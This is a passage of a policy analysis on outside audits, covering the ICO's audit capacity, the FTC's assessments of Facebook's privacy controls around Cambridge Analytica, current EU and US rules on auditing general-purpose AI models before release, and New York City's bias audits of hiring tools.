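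Only China limits how long an auditor can stay. The same firm, or the same lead auditor, may not audit a company more than three times in a row. An auditor who has to leave has less reason to please the client, but with an audit every two years, the limit takes about six years to force a change. It also doesn't address firms that hope to sell the company consulting work afterwards.

Under India's reporting duty, the company must make sure that the auditor's significant observations reach the Data Protection Board, so it cannot withhold every unfavorable finding. But the company chooses the auditor, who decides which observations are significant.

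None of these laws requires anyone to publish the full report. A Marlow user in Britain might read an executive summary, but a user in California would probably see nothing.

### How much auditing takes place

The ICO completed 54 audits and 31 follow-up audits in the year to March 2026, according to its *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026). It had the equivalent of 1,050 full-time staff, and its *March 2026 management accounts* put its spending for the year at £106.4 million. Those resources cover all its work, including freedom of information cases and tens of thousands of phone calls a quarter. Its *Performance overview* shows that it received 76,743 data protection complaints over the same year, up from 42,315 the year before.

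The 54 audits produced more than 1,200 recommendations, and the organisations accepted 99 percent of them at least in part. The auditors may have been persuasive, or the recommendations may have been undemanding. Organisations that volunteer for an audit are also more likely to take advice. For the last quarter, the ICO reported that organisations had completed or were acting on all 359 accepted recommendations it checked, but they had completed only 203 of them (57 percent). The figures combine compulsory and consensual audits, so they do not show how often the ICO used its power to compel an audit.

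Formal penalties are rarer than audits. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, criticised the ICO for imposing two fines under the UK GDPR that year and issuing no enforcement notices, when Germany and Spain had each imposed more than 200 fines. For the following year, Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, in *The ICO at a turning point*, count eight fines, worth £32.4 million in total, and two enforcement notices. They also report that only 2 percent of the data breaches that organisations reported to the ICO led to a formal investigation. A regulator can reasonably prefer advice to fines, but infrequent enforcement gives a company less reason to check its filter carefully.

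EU regulators describe similar pressures. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) interviewed 70 officials from the data protection authorities of all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. In the FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024), a large majority said that shortages of money and staff were a major obstacle to fulfilling all their legal duties. The GDPR requires the authorities to deal with every complaint, including petty and repetitive ones, and some officials said this left their authority unable to start its own investigations. Audits that are not prompted by a complaint therefore tend to be dropped, but new AI products need them because users cannot complain about harms they have not yet noticed.

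Besides funding problems, several officials reported difficulty recruiting people with the right legal and technical skills, partly because private companies compete for them. They also found electronic evidence difficult to assess, and said that in many countries companies under investigation had no duty to cooperate. The GDPR itself requires companies to cooperate with the authority on request, so the officials may have meant that national procedures gave them no quick way to enforce this duty. The FRA recommended strengthening it.

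These interviews describe what officials found difficult, but they don't measure how many audits each authority failed to do. They also predate the recent rise in complaints in Britain, and some authorities may have grown since. Still, they suggest that a regulator with the power to test Marlow's filter may not have the staff to do it.

The ICO has more powers than it has used with the companies that build large AI models. It can demand entry, watch systems run and now order an expert report. By the spring of 2026, it had sent these developers a request for information and was discussing their written responses with them.

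## Facebook's privacy assessments under US Federal Trade Commission orders

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor, an option for regulators that lack the staff to audit a company themselves. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) examined Facebook's privacy controls and concluded in 2013, 2015 and 2017 that they worked. In 2014 an app collected personal data that its developer later sold to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook found out in late 2015. PwC gave clean opinions for both the period in which the data was collected and the period in which Facebook found out.

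### The 2012 order

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012), Facebook had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and obtain assessments of it from a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional". The first assessment covered 180 days, and later ones were to cover two-year periods for twenty years. Facebook chose the professional, but an FTC official had to approve the choice and give written reasons for any refusal.

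The order does not mention fees. Facebook engaged PwC and presumably paid it, but their contracts are not public.

Each assessment had to list Facebook's privacy controls, meaning the policies and procedures it used to manage privacy risks. It had to explain why they suited a company of Facebook's size and how they met the order's requirements. It also had to certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment, but later ones only on request. The order did not require Facebook to tell its assessor about problems.

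The FTC (2012) called these assessments "privacy audits" in a reply to a public comment on the settlement, but PwC carried out an attestation.

### How an attestation works

In an attestation, the company's managers make a written claim about the company, and an accountant examines evidence and gives an opinion on whether the claim is fair. The managers also choose the criteria for judging the claim.

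Suppose Marlow, the invented social network, asserts that it "has a process for removing health posts" from its training data. An assessor reads the written procedure, interviews the engineer and watches the filter run. The assessor can truthfully report that Marlow has such a process, even if the filter misses 40 percent of the posts. If Marlow had asserted that the filter removes 99 percent of them, the assessor would have had to measure the share it removes.

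In the letter that accompanied the first report, Facebook (2013) said PwC had spent fifteen weeks working at its headquarters, held more than 65 meetings with staff, and reviewed policies and "representative data sets". But PwC's opinion was on "Management's Assertion", a set of nine statements that Facebook had written. Some were easy to satisfy, such as the statement that Facebook had put one or more employees in charge of privacy. A more demanding one was that Facebook disclosed personal information to outside developers only for purposes it had told users about, and with their implicit or explicit consent.

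Under each statement, Facebook listed the controls meant to make it true, and PwC tested those controls. The report gives user complaints and checks for apps without a working link to a privacy policy as two examples of how Facebook detected misuse by outside apps, but an app could have a working link and still sell its users' data.

PwC also excluded compliance with privacy law from its assessment. In the public version of the 79-page report, almost all of the tables of controls, tests and results, which run from page 21 to page 76, are redacted. Facebook had requested the redactions, arguing that the details would help hackers and competitors.

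### The warning about phone makers

Facebook required phone makers to go through a certification process before it gave them special access to users' profiles. For the 2013 report, PwC tested the arrangements with Microsoft and with Research in Motion, which made the BlackBerry. According to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018), PwC found "limited evidence" that Facebook had monitored whether the companies followed its data policies. PwC warned that without thorough monitoring, Facebook would have more trouble detecting privacy settings that the phone makers had implemented wrongly, but it still gave a clean overall opinion.

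Facebook then replaced the control. The new one required manufacturers to agree to Facebook's data use policy instead of asking them to validate their compliance (MLex, *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, 2019). PwC tested the new control in its next two assessments and listed no exceptions.

Suppose ten phone makers sign the policy and two of them ignore users' settings. Under the old control, PwC would look for evidence that Facebook had checked the phone makers' compliance, and would accurately report that it found little. Under the new control, PwC would find ten signed agreements and accurately report no problem. A developer could weaken an AI audit in the same way by replacing the claim that Heron completes fewer than 10 of 100 hacking tasks with the claim that the developer's staff test every model for hacking.

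The public learned of the warning only in late 2018, when Senator Ron Wyden released a letter in which Facebook described it. That June, the *New York Times* had reported that some manufacturers could retrieve personal information about users' friends, including friends who believed they had blocked this sharing. Facebook maintained that the 2012 order allowed this, because it treated phone makers as "service providers".

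### Two clean opinions and Cambridge Analytica

PwC's second report covered February 2013 to February 2015. FTC staff asked how it had dealt with companies that Facebook had bought, and they wanted PwC to verify the answer in detail. PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it. The two letters that Facebook (2015) sent in July of that year show that PwC had left out affiliates that Facebook ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. By then the programme had 61 controls. The FTC asked about acquisitions again in 2017.

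Neither exchange dealt with the app that had collected the Cambridge Analytica data. According to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), the data was collected in 2014, within the period of the second report, and Facebook discovered the sale in late 2015, within the period of the third. The campaign group EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy of the third report, says 87 million users were affected. In an opinion dated April 2017, PwC said the controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* reports that PwC again based this opinion on the programme "set forth in Management's Assertion".

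AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) could not establish from the redacted report whether Facebook had told PwC what it had learned. PwC declined to comment, and a Facebook executive said only that the company remained "strongly committed to protecting people's information".

PwC's fourth assessment, which it gave Facebook in June 2019, was very different from the first three. PwC said it had been unable to complete the work but would otherwise have concluded that the controls were not effective enough to give reasonable assurance. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC found fault with how Facebook authorised outside developers, handled privacy incidents, trained staff and vetted new products. By then, however, the FTC's investigation of Facebook had been public for more than a year, and Congress had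 questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

### What the critics said, and the replies

Chris Hoofnagle, a law scholar at Berkeley, had criticised the system two years before the scandal, after studying FTC assessments of Google and the networking company TRENDnet. Hoofnagle (2016) noted that accountants use "assessment" as a technical term for a less intense examination than an audit. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, many policymakers did not know the difference, so the FTC and the companies could promote assessments as an effective tool. The abstract also describes assessments as a "lucrative and growing business" for accounting and security firms.

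Megan Gray, who had previously worked at the FTC, called such assessments potentially circular in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), because managers assert that they have a reasonable privacy programme and the assessor certifies this based on their assertion. She argued that FTC privacy cases usually arise from something a company overlooked or failed to disclose properly, which a review based on management's account will rarely uncover.

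Gray also listed what seemed to be missing from the published parts of the Google and Facebook reports:

- a map of where users' data went, inside and outside the company
- any test of whether users had understood and agreed to what the company did
- a check on privacy promises the company had made outside its official policy
- known violations from the period under review

Google's first assessment supports her last point. It covered a period when Google bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, but the public version does not mention this. PwC, again the assessor, gave Google a clean report. MLex notes that the FTC sued Google after a newspaper story, not because of anything in an assessment.

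Gray overstates parts of her case. PwC did test evidence, so "circular" describes the worst possible attestation better than it describes Facebook's. She also writes that Facebook's criteria "bear no resemblance" to the accounting profession's privacy principles, but several of the nine statements follow those principles almost heading by heading. Facebook's version lacked their detail. Gray accepts that a sufficiently detailed attestation "will look very much like an audit", which suggests that the method can work if someone other than the company being assessed sets the benchmarks.

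Those who replied to criticism of the assessments conceded a good deal. According to an analysis by the privacy profession's association (IAPP, 2018), PwC appeared to accept, in comments to the *New York Times*, that an assessment certifies compliance with a standard the assessed company has set for itself. FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter said that the agency's enforcement work extended "far beyond what can be gleaned from an isolated assessment". David Vladeck, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau and promoted the assessments in 2012, told MLex: "Now that we know what we know, we probably would write them differently."

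### Which failure did the damage

The record does not establish that Facebook's fee biased PwC's assessments. Facebook was PwC's client both in 2013, when PwC recorded the warning about phone makers, and in 2019, when it reported that the controls had failed. These reports don't rule out bias, because PwC's overall opinion in 2013 was still clean, and by 2019 a favorable report would probably have hurt PwC more than losing the client. The fee may have discouraged PwC from objecting when Facebook replaced a hard control with an easy one. Experiments on who pays the auditor are better evidence of that pressure than a single case.

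PwC's work covered both the phone makers and Facebook's platform for outside apps, so leaving out the affiliates, though a gap in scope, does not explain either episode.

In the case of the phone makers, the problem was the criteria. An assessor chosen and paid by the FTC could have run the same test of the new control and also reported no exceptions. If the FTC had instead made Facebook keep the original control, PwC would have had to report in 2015 whether the monitoring had improved. PwC had grounds to object to the criteria, because Gray cites a professional standard under which criteria must not omit factors that would alter the conclusion. The FTC could also have objected, as it had received the warning in 2013.

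The Cambridge Analytica failure is harder to diagnose. If Facebook did not tell PwC what it had discovered, the main problem was the evidence PwC received, and better criteria might not have helped. If PwC knew and decided that the sale did not count against any of the listed controls, the problem was the criteria and PwC's judgement. An assessor who could read Facebook's own records of developers breaking its rules would have had a good chance of finding the case, much better than one relying on interviews and policy documents.

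The FTC's chairman, Joseph Simons, blamed the assessors. In an October 2019 letter obtained by Communications Daily and reported in *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019), he wrote that the agency had "effectively removed" insufficiently rigorous assessors, "in this case and others", by not approving them again. This criticism is fair but incomplete, because replacing PwC would not have stopped Facebook from writing its own test.

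### The 2019 settlement

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the government's claims that it had violated the 2012 order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists the allegations that Facebook had misrepresented how far users could control their data and what it made available to third parties, and had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. Facebook neither admitted nor denied them. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also rewrote the rules for assessments.

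| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor | Facebook | Facebook, with the approval of a board committee of independent directors |
| Government approval | An FTC official | An FTC official; the Justice Department has the same right |
| Removing the assessor | No rule | Facebook needs a majority vote of the committee |
| What Facebook must tell the assessor | No rule | All material facts |
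| Basis for findings | Methods "generally accepted in the profession" | Specific evidence, with reasons why it is sufficient |
| Misuse of data by outside companies | No duty to report it to the assessor | A report to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming a case with 500 or more users |
| Reports after the first | To the FTC on request | To the FTC within ten days of completion |

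The best-known change is that no finding in an assessment "shall rely primarily on assertions or attestations by Respondent's management". The assessor must sign a statement that no finding did. California later adopted a similar rule for cybersecurity audits.

The rule against relying primarily on management's assertions addresses Gray's circularity problem, but it might not have changed either of the episodes that embarrassed PwC. A phone maker's agreement to a policy is a document, so an assessor who checks it is not relying on management's assertion. Because the rule says "primarily", assessors can also still use managers' statements if they rely more on other evidence. As in California, all of the evidence can still come from the company.

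Had the order's duty to report misuse been in force at the time, Facebook would have had to tell PwC about Cambridge Analytica within 30 days of confirming what had happened. If Facebook changes a safeguard partway through an assessment period, the assessor must judge the new version separately and explain the basis for doing so. This makes it harder to replace a safeguard unnoticed. The assessor must also look for gaps and measure Facebook against ten elements that the order prescribes. The assessor meets the independent directors without management at least once a quarter.

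Facebook kept some control. It still picks the candidate for assessor and designs most of the safeguards that the assessor tests. It can withhold documents from the assessor under a reasonable claim of legal privilege, although it must still disclose material facts. The FTC approves the assessor but not the plan of work. It had given itself the power to approve the plan in a 2017 order against the rewards company Upromise, after accusing the company of submitting assessments that were too narrow. Including that power in Facebook's order would have dealt with the criteria more directly than the rule on management's assertions does.

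### What the next assessor found

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new rules, covering the six months to April 2021. Swift (2021), in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses,'*, describes the executive summary of its 230-page report. Protiviti found that the foundations of an effective programme were in place and that its structure was logical. But it also found that "substantial additional work is required", that Facebook had moved too slowly in some areas, and that it still needed to develop independent privacy standards and oversight within the company.

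Protiviti said it had not relied on management's assertions, and it based its evaluation on principles from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Both are improvements on the 2013 assessment. However, the order required the assessor to look for gaps, and a six-month-old programme was bound to have some, so finding them does not show that Protiviti would have detected another case like Cambridge Analytica.

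Facebook accepted the criticism. Its chief privacy officer for products, Michel Protti, told MLex that the report presented "an objective view of our program". In public he emphasised the progress, writing in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021) that the FTC agreement had improved "virtually every aspect" of Facebook's approach to privacy.

Outsiders could not judge between the two descriptions because Facebook and the FTC had blacked out the specific gaps and weaknesses before releasing the summary. They had also blacked out the number of people Facebook had hired to work on privacy. Swift attributes the extent of the redactions to a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The decision requires the FTC to accept a company's view of what is confidential unless the agency can show that the company does not treat the information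 as confidential. A fuller version, also with passages missing, came out later. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that this version described new safeguards for face recognition and for phone numbers that users had supplied for security purposes.

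## What current rules require before a general-purpose model is released

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to commission an outside audit before releasing a general-purpose model. EU law requires tests, but the developer's own staff can run them. Most large Western developers have also signed a code that adds outside testers. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but face no legal penalty if they don't.

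The rules that apply depend on the size of the model and the company. Suppose Heron's maker has annual revenue of $20 billion, used 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train the model, and plans to release it in Europe and the US in February 2027. These invented figures put Heron above every threshold below.

### Testing under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has its strictest rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

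- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its hardware against attack

Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. Under the Act's preamble, developers should test a model before it first goes on the market, using internal or independent external testing as appropriate. So Heron's maker could comply with the article using only its own staff, if their tests were good enough.

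If a developer breaks these rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Heron's maker, the maximum would be $600 million.

### Outside testers under the Code of Practice

A developer can show that it complies with Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed that summer, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

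Signatories to the Code commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. This testing is part of the risk assessment they must complete before release. The Code allows two exceptions.

The first exception covers a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already met the Code's conditions for a safe reference model. If Heron's maker later released a smaller Heron that did no better on hacking tests, the company could skip the outside hacking tests. The company itself compares the two models, largely using its own results, but must justify its decision to the AI Office.

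The second exception applies if the company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds no qualified evaluator. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office would need to see the terms the company offered as well as the lack of replies, because evaluators might well turn down an offer of four days and no technical information.

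The Code is vaguer about what evaluators get to see. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Under its definition, appropriate can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They propose a level of access for each:

- for best practice, the evaluator can only query the model and gets minimal information about it, which might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model
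- for the state of the art, the evaluator sees some of the model's internals and gets substantial information, which suits a large jump in ability
- for more innovative processes, the evaluator gets full access to the internals and comprehensive information, which suits a model whose release depends on the results

The researchers' reading is sensible, but it does not bind the AI Office. Until the Office gives its view, Heron's maker could offer the first level and argue that it had met the Code.

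The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. That is several times as long as the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. The Code also bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. If the company complies, this protects a secret test set even when it runs on the company's own servers.

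The company chooses the evaluators and sends the AI Office a report explaining the choice, along with any reports the evaluators have made available. Breaking the Code carries no separate fine, but the company loses its easiest way to prove that it complied with Article 55.

A signatory can do all this without commissioning an audit. An outside evaluator who sets Heron 60 new hacking tasks reports how Heron did on those tasks. Nobody outside the company has to examine how its staff ran the original 100 tasks, or give an opinion on whether the company's claim about Heron is true.

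### The AI Office's own evaluations

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, either to check a developer's compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can fine a developer up to the same 3 percent for refusing.

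The Commission's power to evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent is the strongest of its kind in EU or US law. The Commission picks the evaluator and decides what to examine. But a model can be released without this evaluation. Heron's maker does not need the AI Office's approval to launch, and an evaluation that begins after a request for documents and a scientific alert will probably come too late to inform the launch decision.

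The Commission has been able to enforce these rules, including through fines, only since 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have announced any fines or compelled evaluations under them. The Act does not require it to announce requests for documents or access, so developers may have received unannounced requests.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, share a template. Illinois then adopted the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report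 on each new model.

Neither law requires an outside audit, as Latham & Watkins (2026) note. The transparency report must state how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing the model's catastrophic risks, but Heron's developer could comply by stating that none were involved. If it does use evaluators, it chooses them, and they have no legal right to see anything.

The company must publish the report before or when it releases the model. Release means making the model available to others, so a model used only internally does not need a report. For internal use, the company sends the state periodic summaries of its risk assessments. This leaves a gap, because a model that helps write the company's own code could cause damage before any customer sees it.

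California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In New York, a first violation can cost a company as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million.

### Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028

Illinois is the third state with such a law and the only one of the three that requires audits. Its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in early July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the size thresholds, whichever is later.

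The Illinois Act requires an auditor to examine whether the company has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, but it does not require the auditor to test a model. This is narrower than the description in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which calls the law the first to mandate independent safety audits "of frontier AI models".

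Much of the auditor's work is therefore checking whether the company followed its own framework, which it is required to write and follow. Heron's maker must define the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If it set the hacking threshold at 50 tasks out of 100 and Heron completed 30, Heron would pass, and the auditor could truthfully report compliance. Facebook's assessments had the same weakness, because Facebook wrote the statements that PwC checked.

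The same section gives an ambitious auditor one way around this, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. To check compliance with that rule, the auditor would have to ask whether the company's public claims about Heron are true, and might need to rerun some tests. A less ambitious auditor could check only that the company published its documents on time and had a procedure for reviewing them.

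The company chooses the auditor without state approval. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the results. The auditor must be competent and have access to AI safety experts. The Act has no rule on rotating auditors and does not specify whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read material on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality. These precautions are reasonable, but it is less clear what counts as material. The Act does not mention running the model, interviewing staff or sampling the test logs, and it names nobody to settle disputes about what is necessary.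 However, it requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which gives an auditor grounds to insist on sampling the logs.

The auditor's report must describe the methods and the nature of the information reviewed, but the Act does not expressly require it to list what the auditor requested and did not receive. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, the company can still give them a redacted version. Yet the Act also exempts any unredacted audit reports they hold from public records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain them another way.

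The Illinois Act requires a company to "annually retain" an auditor, but it does not link the audit to a model's release or set a deadline for the auditor to finish. On a literal reading, a model released in January 2028 could be on sale for most of a year before an auditor began work. A buyer who wanted an audit finished before release would have to arrange one separately.

A company that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Heron's maker earns $1 million in less than half an hour. Refusing to give the auditor a document is not a separate violation, so to penalize a refusal, the attorney general would have to argue that the company had failed to have an audit performed as the Act requires.

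Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move away from relying solely on documents that developers write about themselves. An outside auditor does now read those documents, but the Act does not guarantee the auditor any evidence from outside the company.

Other new state laws deal with the auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's SB 813 starts a process to set standards for AI auditors, and its AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing. By the Coalition's account, only Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor.

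### Federal reviews and the White House accord

No US federal law requires an outside audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, creates no duties unless it becomes law. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the federal government can examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their public release (Newsday, 2026). Developers choose whether to take part. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, urged the president to publish the framework behind these reviews. A federal reviewer may see much that a private auditor would not. But if the framework is secret, a hospital that wants to use Heron cannot tell what the reviewers looked for, so the review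 gives it little assurance.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each developer should have internal controls on its models' abilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors to whom all of them report.

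The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies. The White House then announced that each company would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are also to announce by the end of the year how they will implement their technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review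 compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These dates are in an awkward order because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has written its own minimum standards, which the auditor would check. The auditor's task has also become less clear. Assessing whether controls work requires access to the controls and to records of their failures. "Monitor model safety" could mean that kind of assessment, regular testing of the models, or reading a monthly report from the company. Heron's maker could sign a contract for any of these on 30 December and say that it had met the deadline.

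Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different assessments. For example, the firm that designed a developer's controls could also audit them. The criticism is right, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules.

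| | Outside audit required? | When, relative to release | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor can demand | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | No; the developer must test, and can do so itself | Testing expected before first release | The developer, if it uses one | Nothing | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Outside tests of the model, with two exceptions | Before release | The developer | "Appropriate" access, information and time | None of its own; compliance with Article 55 becomes harder to prove |
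| AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model itself | Not tied to release | The Commission | Access to the model, including source code | Same as Article 55 |
| California SB 53 | No; disclosure of any outside involvement | Disclosure at or before release | The developer, if it uses one | Nothing | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No; disclosure, as in California | Disclosure at or before release | The developer, if it uses one | Nothing | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
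| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Yes, of the company's compliance | Yearly, not tied to release | The developer | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Promised | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | The developer | No legal right to anything | None |

### What a developer can lawfully withhold today

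Suppose Heron's maker hires an auditor under the accord. The auditor starts work in January 2027 and asks for the complete log of the hacking tests, a version of Heron that refuses nothing, the weights, the training records and a list of the company's other models. The company can lawfully refuse every request because no American law in force gives a private auditor a right to evidence, so the auditor gets only what the contract provides.

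Some developers give evaluators more access than the law requires. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic considers some information, such as details of computing power and training, too commercially sensitive to publish, and gives this as a reason to show evaluators more than it shows the public, but another developer could cite the same commercial concern as a reason to show an auditor nothing.

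An evaluator working under the EU Code is in a better position, because a signatory that withheld everything could not claim to have given appropriate access. The signatory could still defend withholding the weights, since only the highest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose includes full access to a model's internals. For a minor update, it might also defend withholding its training records and most of its own test results. Even under a generous reading of the Code, the evaluator could not search the signatory's messages for signs that managers had overruled the safety team, because the evaluator's job is to test the model.

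Heron's maker would find it much harder to refuse the AI Office. The Commission can fine the company for withholding documents or access after a formal request, and for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But that evidence goes to the Commission and the experts it appoints, and the company's own auditor has no right to see it.

From 2028, Illinois will narrow what a company can withhold from its yearly auditor. Heron's maker will have to hand over the unredacted versions of its published documents, and it will find it hard to argue that the auditor doesn't need the test results behind them. It could still dispute the auditor's access to the model itself, or to records of models that it says fall outside the audit.

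A developer may withhold some test results from its auditor, but it may not mislead the auditor about them. Suppose Heron completed 6 of the 100 tasks in one test and 30 in a second test that allowed more attempts and better tools. In California, the company may decline to show its auditor the second result. But if that result bears on catastrophic risk and the company tells the auditor that 6 was the highest score, it has probably broken SB 53's ban on materially false statements. An auditor should therefore ask directly whether any other test gave a higher score, and record the answer or the refusal.

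## Writing an audit duty for AI models on the pattern of data protection law

A legislature that wanted to give Heron's auditor a right to evidence could copy six parts of data protection law: a trigger based on likely high risk, a self-assessment with fixed contents, consultation with the regulator when risk remains, audits ordered by the regulator, a rule on acceptable evidence, and fines. The last three would suit general-purpose models with modest changes, but the first three would need to be redesigned because they rely heavily on the company's own judgement of its risks.

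*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from these models. Depending on the type of risk, 62 to 87 percent agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective. But the survey assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. Two laws, one in New York City and one in the EU, already require audits of algorithms. They show what can happen when only the first assumption holds.

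### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or selects job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

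*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only if the software replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its own software does, so two companies with identical software can reach opposite answers. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was exempt, ignored the law, or commissioned an audit and hid an embarrassing result.

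Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16 percent used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records. Some of the audits that used test data took applicant scores from a random number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the ratios between groups come out near 1 however the software scores real applicants. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

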